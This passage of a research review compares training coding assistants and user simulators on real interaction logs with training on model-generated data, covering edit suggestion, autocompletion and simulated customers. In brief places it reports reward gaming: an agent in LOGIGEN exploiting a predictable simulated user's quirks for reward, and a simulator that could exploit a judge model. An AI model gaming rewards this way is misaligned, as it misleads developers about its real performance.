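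The line at 18 seconds is an *intermediate state*. It isn't valid code, and a useful suggestion would complete it. The pull request contains only complete lines, which may be why GitHub's first model avoided suggesting edits to unfinished ones.

The pull request also doesn't record the order in which the changes were made. It lists them from the top of the file to the bottom, so a model can't learn that this programmer fixed the calculation before the call. The problem grows with the number of changes. *EditFlow* (2026) gives an example in which adding one parameter takes eight changes, which could be made in 8! = 40,320 orders. After the programmer makes one of them, only two of the remaining seven follow naturally from it, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, suggested a different one.

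The line at 5 seconds is an abandoned edit that never reaches the pull request, although an assistant could have offered to remove it. Such lines are common. *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets* (Aye, Kim and Li, 2020) found far more code for debugging, logging and quick tests in Facebook programmers' editors than in the company's repository.

At 24 seconds, the right suggestion is none at all. Researchers call such moments *negative examples*, and pull requests contain almost none.

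GitHub's first model suggested too few edits, although a lack of negative examples should make a model suggest too many. GitHub doesn't explain why. Perhaps unfinished code looked so unlike the code in pull requests that the model rarely assigned any change a high probability.

Public data sets have the same gaps. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) builds its examples from commits, the sets of changes that programmers save to a project's history, and uses a language model to judge whether the last change in each follows from the earlier ones. It keeps only commits that add lines without removing any, so it would exclude even the tax example.

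### Real and reconstructed histories of student programs

In *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025), Ross, Srivastava and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using program histories from students on the teaching site Pencil Code. Each history contains every version of a program that the student ran. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model, on these real histories and another on artificial ones, which a simple rule built from the final programs by adding lines until each program was complete.

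The researchers then gave both models programs that had failed to run, written by students who were not in the training data. The model trained on real histories reached a working program 60–64% of the time, compared with 39–45% for the model trained on reconstructed ones.

That test is a little unfair because adding lines seldom fixes a faulty one, so Ross and colleagues wrote a second rule that could add or delete lines anywhere. The model trained on its output still succeeded only 40–41% of the time. They suspect this is because the rule treats all lines alike, whereas students make more mistakes in some places, such as function definitions. A generator that inserts errors at random would presumably have the same weakness.

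The students' histories contain only the versions they ran, so half-typed lines can't explain much of this gap. Failed attempts probably matter more. The advantage depends on the task. For familiar students and assignments, models trained on real histories predicted the final program about as well as models trained on final programs alone.

### Learning when to do nothing

Data recorded from real programmers can still contain too few negative examples. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, describe a second Copilot model, which predicts which line, anywhere in the file, a programmer will edit next. They replayed the recorded sessions from the first model's training set and turned every cursor movement into an example. This produced far more examples of jumping than of staying put, and colleagues who tried the model found it suggested jumps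 too often.

Suppose, for example, programmers who are halfway through typing a name jump elsewhere 10 times out of 100 and stay the other 90. If the training set includes all ten jumps but only five of the 90 stays, jumps make up 10 of the 15 examples, or 67%. A model learns those proportions in supervised fine-tuning, so it suggests a jump where nine out of ten programmers would stay. With no stays in the training set, it would learn to suggest a jump every time.

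Duvvur and colleagues added examples where the cursor should stay, including half-typed names, which serve the same purpose as ProAgentBench's lookalike quiet moments. Accuracy improved on both jumps and stays. They then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Programmers with long-distance suggestions wrote 23% more code through the feature than those with the standard version, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. A further round of reinforcement learning that based rewards on where the cursor actually went reduced the rejections.

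Duvvur and colleagues mention simple filters on the training data, such as requiring the destination to appear in the model's input, but no labelling by a language model. A language model may still have screened the recordings, since GitHub used language models to remove ambiguous examples for its November 2025 release of the first model. That release also trained on data distilled from larger models, so GitHub was using generated data again, this time to supplement the logs.

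Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group gave a language model a larger role in *NES*. They recorded programmers' edits and had the model judge whether each edit followed from the previous ones. If it didn't, they changed the correct answer to "make no suggestion". The programmer had made an edit, so this label describes what an assistant should do, not what the person did.

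| Model predicting the next location | Correct when it should jump | Correct when it should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, prompted | 67.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 75.6% | 81.6% |

These figures compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones, so we can't tell from them whether training on recorded edits works better than training on reconstructed ones. The test examples were also labelled the same way as the training data, which favours the fine-tuned models.

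Chen and colleagues also varied the share of "no edit" examples in the training data for a companion model that writes the edits. Raising it from 10% to 60% increased correct silence from 89.1% to 96.5%, but the share of edits that exactly matched the programmer's fell from 22.1% to 17.3%. They chose 20%. The best share depends on how harmful an interruption is compared with a missed suggestion, which can't be determined from the logs alone.

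The company behind the code editor Cursor builds this trade-off into a reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. After training on users' live responses, with a more complicated reward, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

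GitHub's May 2025 release shows nearly the same pattern, with 18.8% fewer suggestions and a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes and GitHub counts acceptance per suggestion shown, the number accepted stayed about the same. GitHub had added more "no edit" examples and adjusted the threshold for showing a suggestion to make the model suggest edits less often.

Cursor's simplified reward is zero whenever the model suggests nothing, so it doesn't distinguish between times when the programmer was reading and times when they could have used help. GitHub's reward for long-distance jumps avoids part of this problem, since the programmer's next cursor position is known even when the model suggests nothing.

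### Earlier evidence from autocompletion

Autocompletion, an older and simpler feature, offers a list of ways to finish the name a programmer is typing. Researchers traditionally tested it by deleting words from finished code. In *When Code Completion Fails*, Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues tested tools on both these artificial gaps and about 15,000 completions that 66 developers had used, and found the tools far less accurate on the real completions.

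Two studies at Facebook then varied the training data. Aye and colleagues trained identical models on code from the company's repository, on snapshots of files programmers were working on, and on logs of accepted completions. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning*, repeated the comparison with a different setup. The table shows how often each model's top suggestion matched the completion the programmer had accepted.

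| Training data | 2020, whole names | 2020, parts of names | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository code | 20.3% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Snapshots of work in progress | 19.3% | 28.4% | 39.7% |
| Accepted completions | 33.1% | 35.3% | 36.3% |
| Repository code and accepted completions | 31.9% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| Snapshots, then accepted completions | Not tested | Not tested | 41.9% |

Logs lead repository code by 12.8 points in the first column, but about two thirds of that lead disappears in the second. A model that treats each name as one unit can't predict names outside its fixed vocabulary, and the vocabulary taken from repository code lacked 34% of the names that programmers accepted. Splitting names into parts almost eliminates this problem. Most of the original gap therefore came from vocabulary, which developers can fix without logs.

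The snapshots test intermediate states more directly, but they helped only in the 2021 study, not in the 2020 one. In 2020, the snapshot set had only about half as much text as the repository set, and the training examples came from random places in each file, most of which nobody was editing. In 2021, the sets were about equal in size and the recordings included the cursor's position. Either change could explain the different results. Unfinished files may be of little use for training without something, such as the cursor's position, to show which part is unfinished.

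Training on logs also helped in daily use. In the 2020 A/B test, programmers accepted 6.2% more completions a day with the model trained on accepted completions than with the one trained on repository code. The model trained on snapshots made no significant difference.

Repository code still helped when logs were scarce. In the 2021 study, training on repository code before 25,000 logged examples raised accuracy from 20.2% to 37.5%. The benefit shrank as the number of logged examples grew. Similarly, in the later result with professional developers, generated sessions worked best as a first training stage before real ones.

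JetBrains, which makes code editors, also trained a model on logs, but compared it with hand-written ranking rules and not with a model trained on constructed examples. *All You Need Is Logs* (Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model put the correct completion first in 87.0% of lists, compared with 76.1% for the rules. In an A/B test with 477 users, the model reduced the average number of characters typed per completion from 2.07 to 1.83. The training data left out sessions that users cancelled, because these had no correct answer, so the model could learn which suggestion to put first but not when a programmer wanted no list.

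In September 2026, GitHub (2026) extended next edit suggestions in JetBrains editors to jumps between files. The order of edits across files is even harder to reconstruct from finished code. In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026), GitHub reports that training on Microsoft employees' interactions raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it gives no figures. Since 24 April 2026, its policy has also allowed training on individual customers' interactions, including how they move around a project and which suggestions they accept or change, unless they opt out. The policy excludes business customers, so these logs probably underrepresent work on large company codebases.

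## How model-written users differ from real users in conversation

Unlike programming logs, which are mostly edits and cursor movements, conversation logs consist of messages, so a generated user can be unrealistic in its wording and in how it reacts to the assistant.

Developers have two main ways to build a user simulator. They can prompt an assistant model, which gives a role-played user like the one in UserVille, or fine-tune a model on messages from real users, which gives a *log-trained user*. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds the same task of getting an assistant to write a Python function that sorts the integers between 1 and 9 in a list, reverses them and replaces each with its English name. GPT-4o was the role-played user, and the researchers' own model, UserLM-8b, was the log-trained user.

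| Part of the task | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Start with a list of numbers" | "write a python function that accepts an array of integers" |
| Which numbers to keep | "Only want numbers from 1 to 9" | "ignore any number that is not in the 1-to-9 range" |
| Extra demand | None | Use the merge sort algorithm |

When GPT-4o plays the user, its messages give the steps one by one. UserLM-8b's messages request a function, and in one conversation they required a sorting method that the task never mentioned. UserLM-8b added such requirements in 43.8% of conversations across all the tasks, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues give no figure for real people, so UserLM-8b may add requirements more often than they do.

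### Turning a conversation round

Developers train an assistant to write the reply to a user's message. Naous and colleagues swapped the roles, training UserLM to write the user's next message after the assistant's reply. They used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and removed near-duplicates because one prompt template alone accounted for 81,196 conversations. They also split the data by user.

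Each conversation gives one training example per user message, plus one for the ending. If a user sent three messages and left, the model learns to write those three messages and then, after the assistant's last reply, a special marker that ends the conversation. People rarely say they are leaving, so the model has to learn from the context when a conversation is over. The 343,951 training conversations gave about 1.05 million examples.

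UserLM also has to follow a given goal so that people can use it to test an assistant on a chosen task. GPT-4o therefore summarised what the user wanted in each conversation in general terms. For example, a request for five beautiful sights in Algeria would be summarised as wanting recommendations of places to see there. If the summary included every detail, UserLM would just copy it. A general summary leaves the wording and the order of the details to UserLM, which learned both from real people.

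Naous and colleagues checked the result with *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of one), so a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1/7 would have a perplexity of 7. On users' messages from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b scored 7.4, while the assistant version of Llama-3-8B, which has the same size and origin, scored 36.3.

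### What the log-trained user gets right

| | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| Words shared with the summary of the intent | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Likelihood of human authorship, from an AI-text detector | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| F1 for ending the conversation when the real user did | – | 63.5% | 1.4% |
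| Stays in the user's role | – | 94.0% | 38.9% |

The first row compares pairs of opening messages and counts the words they don't share. By this measure, UserLM-8b's openings are as varied as people's, while GPT-4o keeps reusing the same words. GPT-4o also almost never ends a conversation.

In the test shown in the last row, GPT-4o played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer, and GPT-4o gave one in about six cases out of ten. A person who already knew the answer would have had little reason to ask the question.

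GPT-4o's prompt already covered much of this, stating that users make typos, find typing a chore and should reveal their request bit by bit. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar limit to prompting in search conversations, where role-played users wrote 37.5 words per message and real ones 12.8. *AutoSim* tested a terse instruction, repeated revisions of the prompt and examples of real messages. After each attempt, a classifier could still separate simulated sessions from real ones, with a score of at least 0.85 where 0.5 is chance, but changing the model's weights closed the gap.

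These results compare a fine-tuned simulated user with a prompted one. Neither project reports whether a million generated messages would have trained a worse simulated user than a million real ones.

### Why GPT-4o's score fell

Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 maths and coding tasks, each attempted in conversation ten times. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that realistic users are harder to help, and that testing with role-played users overstates how well assistants perform.

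That is probably true to some extent, but the breakdown by task suggests that much of the fall happened because UserLM-8b left out details the assistant needed. The score dropped from 70% to 63% in coding, but from 85% to 46% in maths. The published averages imply that maths made up about 30% of the tasks, so it accounts for roughly 70% of the total fall. Every detail of the maths problems was necessary for solving them, so leaving one out, such as a price needed to work out a bill, made the problem unsolvable. UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of the details, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o.

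Some of this came from the set-up. The researchers discarded any UserLM-8b message of more than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem at once, and they stopped the model from ending conversations. Without these restrictions, it would sometimes have been an easier user for the assistant to help. Real people do leave things out, but nobody gave these 65 tasks to real users, so the right score for GPT-4o could be near either figure or between them.

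### Comparing whole populations of users

A simulator can write convincing messages and still represent only one kind of person. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore compared populations of real and simulated users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with an assistant.

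A language model then described the user's behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated, without mentioning the topic. The descriptions cover how users make requests, respond to answers, give background and express themselves, as well as the function of each message, such as thanking or rejecting. An embedding model converted the descriptions into points, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 500 groups of similar behaviour. Each population of users is then represented by the share of its descriptions that falls in each group.

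The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one such list is from another. If P(c) is the share of real users in group c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones,

forward KL = Σ P(c) ln(P(c) / Q(c))

backward KL = Σ Q(c) ln(Q(c) / P(c))

Suppose half of real users make a polite, complete request, 30% leave out details and the other 20% reject the answer curtly. Among simulated users, the shares are 80%, 19% and 1%.

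| Behaviour | Real | Simulated | Part of forward KL | Part of backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, complete request | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.38 |
| Details left out | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Curt rejection | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Total | | | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Forward KL is large when the simulator misses something that real people do, and here it comes mostly from the missing curt rejections. Backward KL is large when the simulator does something that real people rarely do, and here it comes from the surplus of polite requests. Backward KL is smaller because many real users are also polite, so the simulator is only exaggerating a real habit.

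The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* combines both directions by averaging each population's divergence from an equal mixture of the two. It ranges from 0 to about 0.69 with natural logarithms, and is 0.08 in the example. It is the safest of the published scores to interpret, because the KL values seem to have been shrunk considerably by a step Mehri and colleagues take before calculating them, which is to add a small amount to every group so that none is empty. The sign of this is that JS can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL values, but in their results it is about as large as each one.

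| Compared with real users | JS, coding | JS, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to simulate users | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, log-trained | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b, chosen at random | 0.257 | 0.401 |

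The first row is the baseline, and it is about as low as it could be, because two random samples of 5,000 users from one population, spread evenly over 500 groups, would score around 0.025 by chance. Even the best simulators score far above this baseline.

UserLM-8b has the best score of any single simulator on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, which is also the source of the test conversations, so it may have seen some of them in training. It still does worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on coding. Its strength is tone. It scores 0.356 on communication style in coding, where lower is closer to real users, while 17 of the 22 prompted models score above 0.6, close to the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro is closer to real users in the kinds of request it makes, scoring 0.126 against UserLM-8b's 0.229.

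Mehri and colleagues also looked at which groups of users were nearly all real or nearly all simulated. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely simulated terse, businesslike users who give orders, and it simulated too many who greet the assistant, thank it warmly and say goodbye. Most of the simulators also resemble one another, so testing an assistant against several of them adds less variety than a developer might hope.

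It is less certain how much of the gap comes from the simulators. The real users were talking to ChatGPT, often years ago, while the simulated users were talking to Qwen3.5-122B. A better assistant gives people less to complain about, so the simulated users may have written fewer curt rejections partly because they had less reason to. The floor doesn't account for this, because both groups of real users were talking to ChatGPT. It would be fairer to compare the simulated users with real people talking to Qwen.

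The result also depends on having a model describe the behaviour. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations, every simulator looked close to real users, which they attributed to shared topics and vocabulary. They also tested whether the groups of descriptions make sense to people. Given two descriptions from one group and one from another, 15 annotators picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

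### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a human baseline, which the 65 maths and coding tasks lack. The study used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns for a simulated customer. In 165 of these tasks, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

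The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, and later couldn't identify the order. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished by thanking the agent. It needed three turns, compared with the person's eight. The wider figures show the same differences.

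| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers help the agent by volunteering information early and working around its mistakes, where a person would get annoyed or repeat "Wrong reservation". This is plausible, but they didn't change one behaviour at a time, so they can't say how much of the 14-point difference comes from early information and how much from patience. Politeness alone may well contribute nothing. A follow-up could test this by rewriting the people's own messages as polite full sentences with the same content and seeing whether the agent does better.

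The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were playing customers with invented problems, and people who really want their money back may behave differently. τ-bench also measures success by comparing the final database with an expected one, but participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

Simulated customers also rate agents differently than people do. When asked whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 gave ratings that were higher than people's by more than half the length of the scale.

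Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt that they hoped would make GPT-5-mini behave more like a real user. It told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and an overall index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

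The log-trained user did badly here, in contrast to the UserLM results. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the same index and HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9, while the best prompted model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and people compared with one another scored 92.7. The agent succeeded less often with these trained simulators than with people. UserLM-8b averaged 4.8 names, numbers and codes per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

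Zhou and colleagues blame poor instruction-following, and that seems right. UserLM learned from general intents, but a simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow a page of specific details. The difference in setting may also matter, because UserLM's logs came from people chatting with ChatGPT rather than customers seeking refunds. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) supports this second explanation. It fine-tuned models of at most a billion parameters on real customer chats from a telecoms company's technical support. Human judges and trained classifiers found the best of these models' conversations realistic, while the classifiers easily recognised text from GPT-4o-mini. A simulated user trained on logs may therefore need logs from the setting in which it will be used.

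### Assistant training as a cause

Model-written users probably differ from real ones because of the training that makes a model helpful. A *base model* has only learned to continue text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it to give complete, polite and well-organised answers, which leaves it poorly suited to imitating someone who types three words and leaves.

Naous and colleagues tested this by training UserLM-8b twice on the same logs, once from the base version of Llama-3-8B and once from the assistant version. The assistant-based model did worse on most measures. The AI-text detector rated its messages 56.5% likely to be human-written, compared with 80.2% for the base-based model. The assistant-based model also copied three times as many words from the intent. Training on over a million real examples had not fully removed the assistant's habits. However, the assistant-based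 model stuck to its intent slightly more often, in 97.8% of cases compared with 94.7%.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their assistant versions, without further training. It used MAUVE, which scores how similar two collections of text are overall, from 0 to 1. On three sets of conversations, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against real messages, and the assistant versions scored well below this range.

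One of their tests illustrates the habit. The simulated user had a private list of preferences for a day out, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The assistant version replied that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. On average, people stated 0.9 preferences per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and assistant versions 2.8 to 6.6. Part of that difference is a measurement artefact, because the assistant versions repeat the list's wording, which makes their preferences easier to count.

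The effect extends beyond conversation. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models almost always predicted better than their post-trained versions, and the gap grew from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5. Overconfidence alone can't explain the gap, because the post-trained models' top guesses were also right less often. Further training can also improve predictions, as fine-tuning on people's choices did for the model Centaur, even on experiments outside its training data.

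Most of this evidence points in one direction, but the size of the effect is unclear. In Mehri and colleagues' writing test, the base model Qwen3.5-4B-Base scored 0.557 and its assistant version scored 0.609. Removing the assistant training therefore closed only about 9% of the gap between the assistant version's score and the floor of 0.020. This result comes from one small model on one task, and base models are bad at following a goal, which may hide some of the benefit.

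Other results favor the assistant versions. In Naous and colleagues' tests, base models without fine-tuning predicted users' messages worse than the assistant versions did, usually by a wide margin. On WildChat, even with the summary of the intent, the base version of Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 48.1 and the assistant version 21.4. The chat format may have been unfamiliar to the base models. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, the assistant version of a small Qwen model simulated customers better after fine-tuning than the base version did. Kang and colleagues' comparison varied the prompt as well as the training, because they told the assistant versions to simulate a user but had the base models continue the dialogue.

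### Different models, the same likely text

Wu and Khatua at Stanford propose another cause in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, which describes the month they spent on generated data before turning to real data for HumanLM. One of their examples is a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. A model gave a balanced answer when given a simple prompt and took a side when given a better one, but nearly always for the same few reasons. Real commenters mocked the question or pointed out that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

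Wu and Khatua then measured how predictable such replies are to Qwen3-8B. Replies by GPT-4o-mini were about as probable as Qwen's own, even though a different company made GPT-4o-mini. Human replies were less probable on average, with a much wider spread. They conclude that language models are converging on the same picture of the world, so any of them will write replies from the same narrow range.

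Fortier, Chen and West (2026) present evidence in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrowing starts before assistant training. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand general examples, including 30 that taught it the form of a metaphor but didn't cover time, doubt or the other topics in the test. The model still favoured certain metaphors, such as comparing time to a river. When they added a single training example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still chose the river in 48% of its answers. Its preference changed only when they included five to seven copies of the sandwich example. Fine-tuning could strengthen a preference the model already had, but could hardly create a new one.

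People are fond of rivers too, so some of this may be faithful imitation. Other evidence suggests that later training plays a larger part. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B answer each question in a set ten times. All ten answers amounted to the same thing for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the assistant version. In a second family of models, most of the narrowing came from training on preferences between answers, and only a little from supervised fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues found strong convergence straight after supervised fine-tuning, but they measured similarity of meaning, which is easier to reach than the overlap in wording that Liu measured.

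### How to tell the two causes apart

Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini may predict each other's text well because all language models converge, or because both companies trained them to be helpful in much the same way. Wu and Khatua's measurement can't separate these explanations, because both models are assistants. Repeating it with base models would, since the two explanations predict different results there.

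| Experiment | If assistant training is the cause | If models converge earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Base models from several companies write users' messages | About as varied as people's | Narrow, and alike across companies |
| A base model scores human and generated replies | Human replies about as probable as its own | Human replies still less probable |
| A base model learns only from users' messages | Stays varied | Falls back on its old favourites |

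Kang and colleagues in effect ran the second experiment, on models including Qwen3-8B. The base versions predicted human messages nearly as well as their own, whereas the assistant versions predicted their own far better. This supports the idea that assistant training causes the pattern Wu and Khatua saw. UserLM-8b provides a partial version of the third experiment. Its opening messages were as varied in wording as people's, but they may still have expressed fewer ideas.

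Both causes could be at work: a base model may have mild preferences that assistant training makes much stronger. If assistant training causes most of the problem, developers could fix much of it without any logs by starting from a base model. If the preferences were there before assistant training, only information about real people can correct them. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) suggests that this information can sometimes be supplied without training. It extracted behavioural traits from real coding conversations and put them into the prompts of role-played users. This narrowed the gap in Mehri and colleagues' test, while using personas from a generic collection did not.

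### When a rising reward means little

Wu and Khatua's other experiment comes closest to a matched comparison. They trained one model on 10,000 generated replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same amount of compute and the same form of reinforcement learning. The reward was BERTScore, which measures how similar the model's reply is to the reply in the data. The reward rose steadily on the generated replies and hardly changed on the real ones.

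A reply that resembles the data scores higher when the data are all alike, so a developer who saw only the first curve would wrongly think the method worked. Suppose, using the three behaviours from the KL example, that a simulator gets 1 point for showing the same behaviour as the user in the data and 0 otherwise.

| Simulator | Average reward on generated users (0.8, 0.19, 0.01) | Average reward on real users (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
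|---|---|---|
| Always makes a polite, complete request | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Matches the generated users' mix | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Matches the real users' mix | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The reward rises as the simulator gets narrower. The simulator that never varies scores highest in both columns, and the one that represents real people perfectly scores lowest, even on real data. The reward is also higher on generated users simply because they are more predictable, so comparing the two columns doesn't show which simulator is more realistic.

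This both supports and weakens Wu and Khatua's reading. The flat curve on real replies needn't mean that real data are harder to learn from, since even a perfect simulator would earn a low reward there. They also scored each model against its own kind of data. To find out which data train a better simulator, they would have to test both models on the same unseen replies from real people, with a measure that rewards variety. They limit their conclusion to their own case and expect that a small amount of real data could guide the generation of better synthetic data.

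A different reward might help with either source. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a reply when a judge model can't tell it from the real user's, given that user's earlier messages. In two different domains, this produced more human-like replies than rewarding similarity or training the model to make the real replies more probable, and human judges agreed. The replies matched the real ones in content just as well. The judge is still a language model, though, and a simulator could learn to exploit differences the judge misses.

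## What happens to an assistant trained against model-written users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people judge the results. People liked the assistant trained with a role-played user about as much as the untrained one. They chose over both the assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real people's messages.

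### The training loop

As with UserLM, each practice conversation has a goal that a model summarised from a real WildChat conversation. The simulator receives the goal, but the assistant has to infer it from the messages. The simulator writes a message, the assistant replies, and this continues until the simulator ends the conversation or has written five messages. Two judge models, which also receive the goal, then score the whole conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10.

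The assistant has five conversations from each starting point, and the training algorithm compares their scores. If the scores are 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 7.4 and the standard deviation is about 1.0. The best conversation is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, so training makes the assistant's replies in it more likely and those in the worst conversation less likely. Every reply in a conversation gets the same credit, even a bad reply in a good conversation. Suh and colleagues trained each assistant for about 300 steps of 320 conversations, or roughly 100,000 conversations in total.

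The assistant practises only in situations that its simulated user creates. Suppose a request is vague, and the assistant can either guess what it means, which scores 6, or ask a question. A cooperative simulated user always answers, and the conversation scores 9. If only 40% of real people answer, and the rest type "just write it" or leave, for a score of 3, then asking them would score 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 on average, which is less than guessing. An assistant trained with the simulated user would learn to ask every time, and it would get no practice at replying to "just write it".

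*LOGIGEN* (2026) isolates the effect of predictability by using one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the simulated user at a low and a high temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The agent trained with the nearly deterministic user got worse at its tasks while exploiting that user's quirks for reward. The agent trained with the more random user maintained its performance, including in tests with a different model as the user.

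### Three role-played users and one log-trained user

Suh and colleagues built all four of their main simulators from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three of them role-play a user. The simplest invents the whole conversation from the goal, a more realistic one starts with the real person's opening message, and the third adds a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient person or a careless typist. The fourth simulator, the log-trained user, also starts with a real opening message. They fine-tuned it on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations, following the UserLM recipe.

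The researchers kept the starting assistant, training algorithm, judges and scoring instructions the same throughout. The main assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters.

The test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three judge models that were not used in training vote on whether the reply meets each item on a checklist of about 11 requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than the other assistant's, and a tie counts as half a win.

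| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played, real opening, varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Log-trained, real opening | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Training against the log-trained user raised the share of requirements the assistant met by 10.4 points. The simplest role-played user achieved 24% of that gain, and the best achieved 63%. But the best one used real opening messages, which added 3.0 points, more than the simplest role-played user's entire gain over no training. With an even smaller assistant of 1.5 billion parameters, the four simulators ranked in the same order, and the role-played users achieved 28% to 60% of the log-trained user's gain.

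The comparison is nearly matched for the assistant, since only the source of the user's messages differs. But only the log-trained simulator is fine-tuned, so the benefit could come from the fine-tuning rather than from the real messages.

Another result suggests that the benefit comes from the real messages. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant without any simulator. It read a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote a single reply, which the judges scored. This assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, beating all the assistants trained with role-played users. It was level with the one trained with the log-trained user, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench suits this method because the test has the same form as the training. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the log-trained user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. A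 developer who already has logs may therefore gain little from building a simulator, at least for improving single replies.

### Larger simulators

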